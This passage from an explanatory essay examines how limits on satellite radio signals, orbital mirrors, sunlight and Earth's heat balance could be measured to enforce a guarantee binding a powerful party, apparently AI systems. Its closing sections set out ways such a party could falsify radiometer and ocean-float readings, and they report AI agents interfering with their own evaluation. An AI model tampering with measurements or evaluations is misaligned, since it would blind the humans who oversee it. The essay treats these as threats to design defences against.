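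A floor on every narrow band would also forbid a shade that humans might want. Seeley and colleagues also modelled a shade that blocked all the sunlight between about 1,120 and 1,210 nm, and only that. Water vapour absorbs strongly in parts of that band, so blocking it cools the air as well as the ground. With carbon dioxide quadrupled, temperature stayed within 0.01 K of its original value and rainfall within 0.2%. Their model has no continents, seasons or poles, so the real Earth would not respond so neatly. But if humans ever wanted a shade to offset their own carbon dioxide, this one might be better than uniform dimming, and it would take no light that plants or eyes use. A single floor for all infrared could allow it if the margin were about 6%. The same margin would leave room for the swap that doubles UV-B, so the ceiling on UV-B would have to be much tighter.

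## Satellites: limits by frequency, direction and share of time

Since 2000, satellite operators have worked under about two hundred separate limits on radio signals reaching Earth, which suggests that dozens of limits on other flows could work too. The satellite limits are part of the Radio Regulations, the treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Each limit applies to a band of frequencies and a share of time, and takes account of the direction a signal comes from.

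The limits exist because two kinds of satellite use the same frequencies. A geostationary satellite circles 36,000 km above the equator at the rate Earth turns, so it stays at one point in the sky and a television dish can point at it permanently. Satellites in low orbits, such as SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, cross the sky in minutes. If one passes close to the line between the dish and the geostationary satellite, it can drown out the signal. An ITU seminar paper explains that fixed limits let operators of low satellites protect geostationary ones without negotiating with every other operator.

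### Adding up what a dish receives

The quantity these rules limit is the equivalent power flux-density, or epfd. It is the flux from every satellite of a constellation that is in view, with each satellite's share weighted by how well the protected dish picks up signals from that direction. ITU's *Article 22 Space services*, the relevant part of the treaty, defines it by a formula that can be written as

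epfd = 10 log₁₀ Σ [ pᵢ Gₜ(θᵢ) / (4πdᵢ²) × Gᵣ(φᵢ) / Gᵣ,ₘₐₓ ]

Here pᵢ is the power satellite i feeds to its antenna within a stated bandwidth, Gₜ(θᵢ) is how strongly that antenna concentrates power towards the dish, and dᵢ is the distance between them. These give the ordinary flux arriving at the dish. The last fraction is the dish's sensitivity in the satellite's direction, φᵢ degrees from where the dish points, divided by its sensitivity straight ahead. The logarithm converts the sum to decibels, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so −170 dB means 10⁻¹⁷ W/m².

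These limits apply to a 60 cm dish receiving between 10.7 and 11.7 GHz, in any 40 kHz slice of the spectrum.

| Epfd (dB) | Epfd (W/m²) | Longest time above this level |
|---|---|---|
| −174 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10% (2.4 hours a day) |
| −170.8 | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1% (14 minutes a day) |
| −165.3 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.27% (4 minutes a day) |
| −160.4 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.009% (8 seconds a day) |
| −160 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Never |

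These limits apply at every point on Earth from which the geostationary orbit is visible, and for every direction a dish there might point to face it. Other tables cover other frequencies and dishes up to 18 metres wide.

Suppose two low satellites each deliver 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ W/m² to the ground around such a dish, an invented but plausible figure. Satellite A is 10° from the dish's aim, where the dish is about 1/1,260 as sensitive as it is straight ahead. Satellite B is 40° away, where the dish is about 1/25,000 as sensitive. The weighted sum is

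1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ + 0.08 × 10⁻¹⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ W/m², or −167.8 dB

By interpolation from the table, the constellation is allowed to exceed this level about 0.5% of the time, or seven minutes a day. If the operator turns off A's beam and instead uses a satellite 20° from the dish's aim, the sum falls to −174.2 dB, which the limits allow for more than three hours a day. The number of satellites and their power stay the same, so the whole improvement comes from direction.

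Limits by share of time suit satellites because their orbits spread the peaks out. But 0.27% of a year is about one day, and a party that was bound by such a limit but controlled its own timing could use its whole year's allowance at once. A guarantee to humans that used such limits would also need to cap the length of each peak.

### Checking a constellation before launch

The ITU checks compliance mainly by calculation. The operator files a description of its system, including the maximum power its satellites will send in each direction, and the ITU's staff run it through an agreed program. The program looks for the worst arrangement of satellite and dish, simulates the constellation's motion and compares the results with the limits. Transfinite's *EPFD and Recommendation ITU-R S.1503* describes the algorithm, and Transfinite's *Visualyse EPFD* describes the company's version of the software,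 which it delivered to the ITU.

Like the surveyors' method for measuring daylight, this gives both sides a calculation they can repeat. It also catches a bad design before anyone builds it. But the program checks only a description of the satellites. The operator Viasat complained to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that some companies divide one constellation among several filings, none of which shows its full effect. Amazon, which is building its own constellation, complained that the program overstates interference. It said the program assumes dishes that pick up about six times too much stray signal, and always picks the satellite in the worst position, which no operator would do. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) reports both complaints.

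A country whose satellites pass the test has generally met its treaty duty not to cause unacceptable interference. The smelter at Trail, by contrast, owed compensation for damage even if it kept to its limits. Article 22 adds a second set of limits on what real dishes receive, and exceeding those is a violation. In practice, violators are hard to catch because the interference comes from many moving satellites and may last seconds. The operator SES told the FCC about a prolonged case of accidental interference under the existing rules.

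A guarantee could usefully copy the rule that every satellite must carry equipment that lets its operator stop its transmissions immediately by remote command. Nobody then has to weigh the cost of demolition, as the judge did with the Arbor tower. The equivalent for a giant mirror might be a command that turns it edge-on. Humans would need to control that command, and a party that no longer meant to comply with the guarantee could presumably disable it.

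### Ten operators under one cap

The treaty also caps the combined epfd of all constellations, because operators that each stay within their own limits can still produce a harmful total. Negotiators derived the single-system limits by assuming that the equivalent of 3.5 systems would share each band. If ten systems each used their full allowance, the total could approach three times the cap.

The treaty requires the countries involved to reduce the total, but they have never agreed how to divide the reduction. Equal cuts would penalise operators that had already designed their systems to emit less radio power, while protecting the first operators would leave nothing for latecomers. The FCC notes that the question is still unresolved more than 25 years after the caps were adopted, and gave this as one reason for declining to set its own aggregate limit.

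Several AI systems bound by one guarantee would face the same problem with heat or sunlight. They could divide the total beforehand, or each could accept liability for all of it. Joint liability seems better for humans, because they could act on a measured excess without finding out which system caused it. It would also give the AIs a reason to watch each other.

### The fight to loosen the limits

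SpaceX asked the FCC to reconsider the epfd limits, and the agency opened a formal proceeding in April 2025. SpaceX and Amazon argued that the limits were based on satellite designs from the 1990s. Satellites now steer narrow beams, and many geostationary links slow down briefly under noise that would have made older ones fail. According to one American study, geostationary satellites would have to sit at least 25° or 46° apart, depending on the band, to give each other as much protection as the limits require of low satellites. The ITU treats interference between geostationary satellites as negligible once they are more than 6° or 8° apart.

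SpaceX also ran tests in Romania, Colombia, Nigeria, Jordan and Botswana, in which it deliberately exceeded the limits and monitored ordinary geostationary dishes. To comply with the limits, Starlink had served each area with one satellite per frequency and kept its beams 10° away from the geostationary satellites' positions. In the tests it typically used eight satellites and an angle of about 4°. In one test, the geostationary link lost less than 0.7% of its data rate on average. In Colombia, the link was unavailable for an extra 0.05% of the time.

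The geostationary operators replied that their satellites cannot move out of the way, and that they had designed the satellites expecting the limits to last. DIRECTV, a satellite television company, pointed out that SpaceX had tested only one of the two frequency ranges, had not covered a full year of rain and had placed the dishes where the geostationary signal was strongest. It asked for independent tests. The FCC answered that these would be slow and costly, and that no opponent had supplied measurements, although two of the opponents ran low-orbit constellations they could have used to make them.

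Eutelsat, another operator, objected to judging harm by averages. It calculated that a customer might lose 13.6% of their data rate for 1% of a day, or about 15 minutes, even if the average loss stayed within the proposed limit. The FCC called this an unlikely combination of worst cases. The objection still seems sound in principle, because a limit on the average alone would not restrict peaks, as the epfd limits do at several levels.

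On 30 April 2026 the FCC voted to replace the limits within the United States. An operator of low satellites can now negotiate terms with each geostationary operator. Where they have not agreed, it has to meet these conditions:

- It may reduce the average data rate of adaptive links by at most 3%.
- It may make a link unavailable for at most an extra 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.
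- For links that cannot adapt, such as television broadcasts, interference has to stay below about 9% of the receiver's own noise for 80% of the time.
- Its satellites may not transmit to a dish from within 3° of the geostationary satellite it is using.

The operator shows that it complies by calculating its effect on 328 typical links, and it may start service before the FCC has reviewed the result. The FCC expects low-orbit constellations to carry two to eight times as much data in a given area, with economic benefits that may exceed $2 billion.

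*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026) calls the old limits "a precautionary approach". They restricted the signals that arrived, whether or not those signals did harm. The new rules mostly restrict harm to the service people receive, so they allow much more use of the same frequencies. The drawback is that harm depends on what people are doing at the time. Viasat wanted protection for smaller, more sensitive dishes that it might sell in future. The FCC refused to restrict everyone else to protect them, although it can add new links to the list later. The old limits protected some uses that nobody had invented yet. A guarantee meant to last for centuries should probably do the same, because humans cannot list everything their descendants will want from a quiet or dark sky.

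The FCC could act alone because Article 22 allows any country to accept higher levels on its own territory, but the limits still apply elsewhere. The next world radio conference, which can amend the treaty, meets in Shanghai in October and November 2027. *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (Kane and Scherer, 2026), written for a Washington think tank, urges the United States to seek looser limits there. But Via Satellite's *China’s Home Field Advantage at WRC-27 Worries US Operators* (2026) reports that the limits are not on the formal agenda. The 2023 conference agreed only to technical studies "without any regulatory consequences", and in May 2025 the working group could not agree on a title for its document. Since these conferences meet every three to four years, the treaty limits will probably last until at least 2030.

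### Radio noise that no limit covered

Epfd limits apply to signals satellites send on purpose. A satellite's electronics also leak radio waves, as a laptop's do, and radio astronomers suspected that large constellations might leak enough to interfere with their observations.

To find out, Di Vruno, Winkel and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended electromagnetic radiation from Starlink satellites detected with LOFAR*, observed 68 Starlink satellites as they passed over LOFAR, a radio telescope centred in the Netherlands. They listened between 110 and 188 MHz, far below the 10.7–12.7 GHz that Starlink uses to send data to customers. They detected radiation from 47 of the 68. Most of it was spread across the whole range, at 0.1 to 10 janskys, and some came in narrow spikes of up to 500. (A jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz.)

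The team linked each signal to a particular satellite by recording with the telescope as satellites crossed known points in the sky. But one spike, at 143.05 MHz, was a French radar beam reflecting off the satellites. The team attributed the other signals to the satellites themselves.

These signals are weak by television standards. The −174 dB limit for a 60 cm dish is about 10,000 janskys. But radio astronomers study objects fainter than a thousandth of a jansky, so even one jansky of interference can ruin an observation.

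*Bright unintended electromagnetic radiation from second-generation Starlink satellites* (2024), a follow-up with LOFAR, measured 15 to 1,300 janskys between 56 and 66 MHz, and 2 to 100 janskys in two ranges around 120 and 161 MHz. After correction for distance, the second-generation satellites were up to 32 times as bright as the first-generation ones.

Astronomers in Western Australia found the same problem at the site of SKA-Low, a very large radio telescope under construction. Grigg (2023), in *Detection of intended and unintended emissions from Starlink satellites*, used a prototype station and subtracted successive images of the sky to remove the stars and leave the moving satellites. Signals from some satellites reached a million janskys, counting deliberate transmissions as well as leaks. In 2025 the same group published a much larger survey of about 76 million images taken over 29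 days, with 112,534 detections of 1,806 Starlink satellites. In the worst datasets, about 30% of the images showed a satellite.

The survey found 703 satellites emitting between 150.05 and 153 MHz, a range that the treaty allocates to radio astronomy. The limits that protect this range apply only to deliberate transmissions, not to leaked radiation like this. Di Vruno and colleagues calculated the epfd of a full constellation in that range and how weak each satellite's emissions would have to be to meet those limits, but SpaceX was not obliged to meet them. Unlike consumer electronics on the ground, satellites do not have to pass tests for leaked radiation.

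A flux budget could avoid this gap with a default limit that keeps any radiation not listed in the budget close to its natural level. Article 22 sets a similar default for the far side of the Moon. It bans harmful interference with radio astronomy across the entire spectrum, with a few listed exceptions, in the region that the Moon shields from Earth's radio noise. Spacecraft may freely cross the region's boundary as long as they do not cause such interference.

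### Selling sunlight at night

Article 22's limits also apply to radio waves that a satellite reflects. But the Radio Regulations only cover frequencies up to 3,000 GHz, and visible light begins at about 400,000 GHz, so no treaty limits the sunlight a satellite can reflect onto Earth at night.

The American company Reflect Orbital plans to sell such light. In July 2025 it applied to launch a test satellite, Eärendil-1 (TechSpot, *FCC approves giant mirror satellite designed to beam sunlight to Earth*, 2026), and the FCC approved it a year later (Jewett, *FCC Approves Reflect Orbital Demo Satellite to Test Redirecting Sunlight*, 2026). The satellite will unfold a mirror 18 metres square. The company hopes to have more than 50,000 reflectors in low orbit by 2035 (Dickinson, *FCC Approves First Launch for Space Reflector Constellation*, 2026). At the time of the approval, it planned to launch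 the first later in 2026.

The brightness follows from geometry. The Sun is not a point in the sky but a disc about half a degree wide, so even a perfectly flat mirror produces a spreading beam. From 600 km up, the beam lights a patch about 5.6 km across. The mirror's 324 square metres of sunlight then cover some 25 million square metres of ground, which gives

324 / (2.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

of full sunlight. Direct sunlight at the ground is about 100,000 lux. If the mirror has to tilt by 45° to aim its beam, the patch receives roughly 1 lux, several times the light of a full Moon. It would take around 20,000 such mirrors, all aimed at one patch, to give a solar farm a fifth of strong daylight, and each would be in range for only a few minutes at a time. Larger mirrors would reduce the number.

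Many astronomers objected to the plan. The air scatters light out of the beam, so the sky brightens well beyond the patch, and a beam that swings between customers can sweep across places that didn't order any light. The mirror could also harm the eyesight of anyone who caught it in a telescope, because they would be looking at an image of part of the Sun's surface. The company has said its light will be brief and local, and that it will avoid observatories. *Reflect Orbital just got permission to launch its 1st space mirror* (Wall, 2026) quotes the company describing its product as "transformative, clean technology the world urgently needs". A single test mirror will do little damage, so most of the disagreement is about the thousands that might follow.

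Astronomers have also proposed limiting the number of satellites. Companies have filed plans for about 1.7 million, and about 14,500 are in orbit now. *1.7 Million Satellites* (Canales, 2026) reports that a European Southern Observatory study called for a cap of 100,000. Such a cap is easy to check, but it counts a dim satellite the same as a giant mirror. The International Astronomical Union instead has a voluntary recommendation to keep satellites fainter than magnitude 7, just too dim to see with the naked eye. From inside its beam, Eärendil-1 would be about 250 million times brighter than that.

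### Why a limit on energy does not protect the night

None of this would measurably change Earth's energy balance. One 18-metre mirror facing the Sun intercepts about 440 kilowatts, or one part in 400 billion of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. If all 50,000 were the same size and sent all their light to Earth, they would add 22 gigawatts. Averaged over Earth's surface, that is 0.00004 W/m², about a ten-thousandth of the extra heat needed to warm Earth by 0.1 K.

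A limit on total sunlight would permit far more than this. Suppose a bound party added 0.1% to Earth's sunlight, no more than the Sun's output varies over its eleven-year cycle, and spread it evenly over the night side. Each square metre there would receive about 0.7 watts. After losses in the air, this would light the ground at around 50 lux, like a dim living room, from dusk until dawn. Adding 1% would make the whole night as bright as an office.

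A night that bright would disturb sleep. Evening light suppresses melatonin, a hormone that helps the body keep track of night. Andrew Phillips and colleagues found in 2019 that about 25 lux halved the average person's melatonin, though the level needed ranged from 6 to 350 lux between individuals. One mirror delivering 1 lux outdoors would therefore probably not disturb people sleeping behind curtains, but a few dozen aimed at the same town might.

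Many animals respond to much weaker light. Some corals release their eggs together a few nights after the full Moon, timed by the dark interval between sunset and moonrise. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. In New York, Benjamin Van Doren and colleagues used radar to study migrating birds around the Tribute in Light, a memorial that shines powerful beams into the sky one night a year. They estimated that the light affected about 1.1 million birds over seven nights. The birds circled in the beams but dispersed within minutes when the organisers switched the lights off.

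A clear, moonless night gives about 0.001 lux of natural light, so a 1 lux beam makes the ground a thousand times brighter. This affects astronomers because some of that light scatters back into their telescopes' view. A guarantee could limit added light while the Sun is below the horizon to perhaps a tenth of the natural level. People could check this anywhere with a cheap light meter designed for dark skies.

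This ceiling would still allow an important harm, streaks across long-exposure photographs of the sky. Five thousand satellites of magnitude 7 above the horizon at once would leave such streaks, yet together they would add only 0.00002 lux, or 2% of the natural light. Preventing the streaks would require a second limit on the brightness and number of moving points. The epfd formula suggests combining the two limits by weighting light according to how strongly it affects a specified receiver. A telescope, a sleeping person and a turtle would each need a separate weighting, as dishes of different sizes do in Article 22.

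Local consent works fairly well for narrow radio beams but is less suitable for light. A town might buy an extra hour of evening light for a festival, and on a cloudy night the clouds would scatter some of it onto neighbouring areas. Drafters could allow such purchases only where the scattered light stayed below the ceiling outside the town. Birds passing overhead would still be exposed to the light, and they cannot consent to it.

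## Measuring sunlight and Earth's heat balance without trusting the other party

A cheap light meter can detect light added to a dark night because any increase stands out. A loss of daylight is harder to detect because it would be a small fraction of a very bright total. Satellites have measured total sunlight continuously since 1978, and their record is a good guide to how small a loss humans could detect with their own instruments.

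### Measuring sunlight with a heater

The satellites all use the same kind of detector, which Kopp and Lean (2011) describe in *A new, lower value of total solar irradiance*. It is a cavity radiometer, a small hollow container with a black lining that absorbs nearly all the light entering it. A measurement has four steps:

1. A shutter blocks the Sun while an electric heater holds the cavity at a constant temperature. The instrument records the heater's power, P₁.
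2. The shutter opens, and sunlight enters through a hole whose area, A, engineers have measured very precisely.
3. The sunlight warms the cavity, so the heater needs less power to hold the same temperature. The instrument records the new power, P₂.
4. The difference between the two powers is the sunlight absorbed. Dividing by the area of the hole, and by the fraction a of the light that the cavity absorbs, gives the irradiance:

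S = (P₁ − P₂) / (aA)

Suppose the hole is half a square centimetre, the cavity absorbs all the sunlight that enters, and the heater's power drops from 100 milliwatts to 31.95. The sunlight is then 0.06805 / 0.00005 = 1,361 W/m². This raw figure changes by nearly 7% over the year, so scientists still have to scale it to Earth's average distance from the Sun, which they get from laser and radar ranging.

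The method measures sunlight as an equivalent amount of electrical power, which any national standards laboratory can measure. Its weakness is that the cavity's black lining ages in the Sun, so most instruments carry spare cavities that they open only rarely. Scientists correct for the ageing by comparing the worn cavity with a fresh one.

### Why the accepted value fell

In the 1990s scientists settled on a total solar irradiance of 1,365.4 ± 1.3 W/m². In 2003 NASA launched a new radiometer, the Total Irradiance Monitor, which gave a lower value. Kopp and Lean put it at 1,360.8 ± 0.5 W/m² for 2008, when the Sun was at the minimum of its eleven-year cycle. The Sun had not dimmed, yet the two values differ by 4.6 W/m², more than three times the older value's estimated uncertainty.

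The main cause was the order of two holes. Each radiometer has a precise hole that defines the beam and a larger one that limits the field of view. The older designs had the larger hole in front and the precise one deep inside, which let in two to three times as much light as intended. Some of the excess scattered into the cavity. TIM has the precise hole at the front, which keeps the excess light out.

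Researchers tested this explanation at the Laboratory for Atmospheric and Space Physics (LASP) in Boulder, Colorado. They shone a beam as strong as sunlight into a vacuum chamber and compared each radiometer with a reference detector traceable to the US standards institute, NIST. A ground copy of TIM read only 0.037% low. When they widened the beam to light the front of three older-style instruments, scattered light raised the readings by 0.04% to 0.15%.

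That is less than the gap of 0.34%. In another group of instruments, light bending at the edge of the front opening added 0.13%. A ground copy of a European radiometer overstated the beam's power by 0.73%, for reasons Kopp and Lean call poorly understood.

This history shows a risk in drafting a guarantee. A floor set in 1995 at 0.3% below the accepted value would have been 1,361.3 W/m². The first accurate instrument would have put the bound party in breach, even though that party had done nothing to reduce the sunlight.

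### Floors of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%

An instrument can detect a change even if its readings are not close to the true value, as long as its error stays the same. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy can still show that someone has lost weight. TIM is accurate to about 0.035% and drifts by about 0.001% a year. The older instruments were much less accurate, but they could still follow the solar cycle, in which sunlight rises and falls by about 0.12%. Each new satellite went up while an old one was still working, so scientists could compare the two and shift one record to match the other.

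The table takes 1,360.8 W/m² as normal and compares the error in each value with the margin that a floor allows.

| Floor | Level (W/m²) | TIM's error | Error in the 1990s value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% below normal | 1,359.4 | A third of the margin | 3.4 times the margin |
| 0.3% below normal | 1,356.7 | An eighth of the margin | Slightly more than the margin |
| 1% below normal | 1,347.2 | A thirtieth of the margin | A third of the margin |

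A large group of sunspots can cut sunlight by as much as 0.34% for days or weeks. Sunspots alone would therefore sometimes push daily readings below a 0.1% floor and could bring them close to a 0.3% one. Averaging over several months removes most of these dips.

Alternatively, scientists can subtract them. Kopp and Lean used a model that estimates sunlight from the dark spots and bright patches on the Sun's face. It differed from TIM's daily readings by only about 0.09 W/m². A sudden loss of 0.1%, or 1.4 W/m², would be 15 times that and hard to miss. (They had fitted the model to TIM's own data, so the match is a little flattering.)

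A slow loss is much harder to detect. If a party dimmed the Sun by 0.001% a year, the loss could stay within TIM's drift for a century before reaching the 0.1% floor. Honest scientists already disagree about changes of this size. One combined record from the older satellites shows sunlight rising by about 1 W/m² between 1986 and 1996, but two others built from overlapping data do not.

A break in the record would also make small changes harder to detect. If every instrument failed and humans later launched a new one as accurate as TIM, the readings before and after the gap could each be off by 0.035%, so the comparison between them would be uncertain by about √2 × 0.035%, or 0.05%. That is accurate enough to enforce a 0.3% floor but leaves little margin for a 0.1% floor.

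A floor of 1% avoids nearly all these problems, since no known variation of the modern Sun comes near it. But it permits a loss of sunlight large enough to cool Earth noticeably, and a growing swarm of collectors would block that much only late in its growth.

### A small difference between large flows

A ceiling on heat needs a different measurement. Scientists calculate Earth's energy imbalance, N, as

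N = S/4 − R − E

where S/4 is incoming sunlight averaged over the globe, R is the sunlight Earth reflects and E is the infrared it emits. Loeb (2026), in *State of CERES*, gives averages for the ten years to February 2026 that work out as

340.23 − 98.11 − 240.87 = 1.25 W/m²

An error of only half a percent in the emitted infrared would be as large as the answer.

R and E come from CERES, a set of NASA radiometers pointed at Earth. Shankar (2026) explains in *CERES Instrument Status* that one channel measures reflected sunlight and another measures everything from ultraviolet to far infrared. By day, subtracting the first from the second leaves the emitted infrared. The team checks the instruments for drift using onboard lamps, warm black surfaces of known temperature, and views of the Sun through a special mirror.

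On the newest instrument, the two ways of checking the all-wavelength channel have drifted apart by 0.13% per decade. This small drift matters because an uncorrected error of that size in measuring all the radiation leaving Earth would amount to about 0.4 W/m² per decade.

The absolute error is far larger. According to NASA, the satellites alone give an imbalance of about 4.3 W/m², while the ocean's warming implies about 0.71. Scientists therefore adjust the satellite record so that its average matches the ocean estimate. This means the average size of the imbalance comes from thermometers in the sea, and the satellites mainly show how it changes.

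About nine-tenths of the extra heat goes into the ocean, where some 4,000 drifting floats measure temperature down to about 2,000 metres. An imbalance of 1 W/m² delivers 1.6 × 10²² joules a year to the whole planet. If nine-tenths of that warms the top 2,000 metres of the sea, the average rise is about

(0.9 × 1.6 × 10²²) / (2.7 × 10²⁴) ≈ 0.005 °C per year

where the lower figure is the heat needed to warm that water by one degree. Nobody could find such a small change with a few thermometers, but thousands of them over many years can.

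### A rise that scientists have only partly explained

The imbalance has more than doubled from 0.53 W/m² in the ten years from March 2000. Over the full record it has grown by 0.46 ± 0.16 W/m² per decade. Earth absorbed 1.39 W/m² more sunlight and emitted 0.67 W/m² more infrared in the last ten years of the record than in the first ten. Incoming sunlight rose by only 0.09 W/m², so nearly all of the extra absorption came from the planet becoming darker.

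The rise has not been steady. Loeb (2026) reports in *Earth's Energy Imbalance* that the recent excess has eased considerably after a long, unprecedented increase in emitted infrared, and puts the present imbalance at roughly 1 W/m².

The ocean record is a useful check on the satellites' trend, because adjusting the satellites' average does not change their trend. Loeb (2025), in an earlier *State of CERES*, compared the two records for 2005 to 2024 and found a rise of 0.54 W/m² per decade from satellites and 0.46 from ocean and other direct measurements. A workshop in March 2026 compared estimates for the same period and found about 0.45 from satellites but only 0.3 from direct measurements. In both comparisons, the satellite and direct estimates agree within their errors, though the errors are large. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth's Energy Imbalance Growing?* reports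 that the 44 researchers at the workshop settled on a range of 0.3 to 0.5.

Scientists know fairly well where the extra heat enters. In *Dynamical regimes reveal drivers of Earth's growing energy imbalance*, Singer, Hadas and colleagues divided the planet into five kinds of region. The midlatitude storm tracks and the subtropical oceans, where clouds dominate the change, account for 53% of the global trend. The tropical regions where air rises account for another 29%, because of carbon dioxide, water vapour and cleaner air. Melting sea ice around Antarctica also contributes.

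The causes are less certain. Ceppi (2026) finds that low clouds account for about half of the trend, or 0.22 W/m² per decade. Known influences reproduce about 0.17 of that:

- 0.09 from clouds responding to warmer conditions,
- 0.05 from the direct effect of greenhouse gases on clouds,
- 0.03 from changes in particles in the air, and
- the small remainder from natural variation.

Climate models do worse on the total. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that the imbalance is now almost double what models predicted. Participants in the March workshop listed five possible reasons and seem to have voted on them. Twelve chose underestimated influences on the climate, particularly from airborne particles, and eight chose an unusual pattern of ocean warming. Five thought the climate might be more sensitive than expected, another five chose inadequate theory, and nobody chose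 an error in the satellites.

A ceiling on total heating would be hard to enforce because the models do not account for roughly 0.5 W/m² of the present imbalance. A limit of 0.4 W/m² on heat from solar collectors, for example, is smaller than that gap. The party bound by the limit could hide a breach within the gap, or humans could blame that party for heating caused by their own cleaner air.

It would be much better to measure the collectors' heat directly by pointing a radiometer at the cold sky away from the Sun, where 0.4 W/m² would be easy to detect.

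Comparing satellite estimates with ocean measurements would provide a second test. The formula for N counts only sunlight as incoming energy, so if warm collectors sent Earth extra infrared, the ocean would warm faster than the satellite data implied. At present the satellites show the faster rise, the opposite of what extra infrared would cause. The test can detect only heat that starts after the baseline, because adjusting the satellite data to match the ocean would hide any that was already there.

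### Which instruments work in 2026

Sunlight is already measured reasonably well. Kopp (2026), in *Updates (Including Two 'Final' Final Updates) to Total Irradiance Monitor Data*, describes an unbroken 48-year record. NASA has retired the 2003 Total Irradiance Monitor and its first replacement, but a third still works on the International Space Station as part of TSIS-1, an instrument package switched on in 2018. LASP lists a successor, TSIS-2, for launch on its own satellite in 2027, and General Atomics (2026) finished installing the instruments in January. A separate radiometer, DARA, has flown on China's FY-3E satellite since 2021. *Assessment of Instrument Performance of the FY3E/JTSIM/DARA Radiometer* (2025) compares it with TSIS-1 and an older European instrument.

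The heat record is in more danger. In May 2026 six CERES instruments were in orbit on four satellites, with one instrument already switched off to save power. Terra, which carried two of the six, stopped its scientific work this month, as NASA's *Terra Science Ends on December 1, 2026* announced, leaving four instruments on three satellites. Aqua, the oldest of the three, has drifted and now crosses the equator at about 3:30 in the afternoon instead of 1:35, so it observes different clouds.

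The replacement, Libera, should launch in September 2027. It has to overlap with a working CERES instrument, because a new instrument's absolute error could be larger than the trend's total change over several decades. Libera's satellite will share an orbit with the one carrying the newest CERES, but the two will never pass over the same place at the same time. Scientists therefore plan to compare the two instruments indirectly, by comparing each with weather satellites that stay over one spot.

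Loeb warns that no such measurements are planned after Libera. Mauritsen and colleagues write in *Earth's energy imbalance more than doubled in recent decades* (2025) that humanity's ability to observe the imbalance is "rapidly deteriorating". No hostile party has interfered with these instruments, but humans may still lose the record to aging instruments and tight budgets before any guarantee exists.

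### What makes a measurement independent

A reading is independent of the party bound by the limits only if humans control every step that produces it, from the instrument to the published number. The table shows how well today's measurements meet this condition.

| Test | Total sunlight | Earth's energy imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds and launches the instruments? | American and European laboratories, on American, European and Chinese spacecraft | Mostly NASA and its American partners |
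| Who calibrates them? | Laboratories on the ground, then spare cavities in orbit | Lamps, black surfaces and the Sun, with the ocean setting the level |
| How complex is the software? | A short calculation with corrections | Models of clouds, viewing angles and the time of day |
| Do separate methods agree? | Different radiometers do, within known errors | Satellite and ocean trends do, within wide errors |
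| Is there a cheap check on the ground? | Yes, to around 1% | No |

The first row looks better than it is because LASP led the work on TSIS-1, runs the facility that tests sunlight monitors and, NASA notes, also built Libera. A party that corrupted this one laboratory could affect the records of both sunlight and Earth's heat. Europe's EarthCARE satellite has its own radiometer for Earth's heat, but it runs on only 5 days out of 20 and agrees with CERES to within 1% to 3%, so it would expose a large fraud but not a small one.

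Software is probably the biggest difference between the two measurements. A competent student could write the program that turns heater power into irradiance and check it by hand. The CERES software has to infer the radiation leaving in every direction from a view in one direction, and fill in the hours when no satellite was overhead. If an AI system wrote or maintained that code, few people could be sure that it didn't falsify the results.

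Ground checks on sunlight have to allow for the air, which removes some of the beam. Observers can do this with two readings on a clear day. Suppose the air lets through a fraction t of a narrow band of light when the Sun is overhead. When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the light crosses twice as much air, so the fraction is t². The two readings are I₁ = I₀t and I₂ = I₀t², and the light above the atmosphere is

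I₀ = I₁² / I₂

The air's effect cancels out only if the air stays the same between readings. If t changes by 1%, the answer is wrong by 2%. Averaging over many days and mountaintops reduces the error, perhaps enough to check a 1% floor but not a 0.1% one. The best ground comparisons of sunlight radiometers had errors of 0.14% to 0.3% even when the instruments were side by side.

Balloons are a middle option that a small country can afford to launch. At 40 kilometres, a balloon is above more than 99% of the air. After it lands, its radiometer can go straight to a laboratory for testing, unlike a satellite's.

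The cheapest check is to look at the Sun through eclipse glasses. When Venus crosses the Sun, it blocks about 0.1% of the light, and people can see it as a black dot. Anyone who looked would also see a single solid shade that size, but they would not see a swarm of small collectors.

Drafters could set two floors to match these abilities. A breach of the 1% floor, which many people could confirm, would count as breaking the guarantee. A drop below the 0.1% floor would only oblige the bound party to explain itself and open its structures to inspection, since the evidence would come from a few satellites.

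### Tampering from nearby space

A bound party that controlled the space around Earth could reach all the satellites, and it would need very little light to falsify their readings. If it dimmed the Sun by 1%, a radiometer with a half-square-centimetre opening would lose 0.7 milliwatts of light, less than a laser pointer emits. A small lamp or mirror in front of each radiometer could replace that light while the ground below still received less. The replacement light would have to come from very near the Sun's direction, since the instruments detect light from only a small patch of sky, but a party that can park objects in orbit could arrange this without much difficulty.

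An instrument's position also affects what it can detect. The older European radiometer that scientists compare with DARA is on a spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres closer to the Sun than Earth is. A shade between that spacecraft and Earth would not change its readings, but satellites in low orbit would measure less sunlight. The difference would help to locate the shade, which is a good reason to keep instruments in both places.

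A subtler party might imitate ordinary faults. It could age a radiometer's lining with extra ultraviolet light, and perhaps damage the spare cavity too so that their readings still matched. It could also make all the satellites fail within the same year, as old satellites might anyway, and dim the Sun during the gap in measurements.

The ocean floats are safer because they are on Earth, among the people the guarantee protects. But their data pass through a few processing centres, and a false correction of 0.005 °C a year would be enough to hide an imbalance of 1 W/m². METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had interfered with their own evaluation in July. Drafters should assume that a party bound by the guarantee might also try to interfere with temperature measurements.

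Several precautions would make this harder. Humans could publish raw heater powers and float readings so that many groups could process them with software they wrote themselves. They could also keep sealed radiometers in vaults in different countries and fly a few, chosen at random, on balloons. The guarantee could make the bound party responsible for the measurements and count any unexplained gap in the record as a breach until humans had restored it. This would give an honest party a reason to protect the satellites and reduce what a dishonest one could gain by breaking them.

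## The CFC-11 emissions of the 2010s: detecting a change in the air and finding its source

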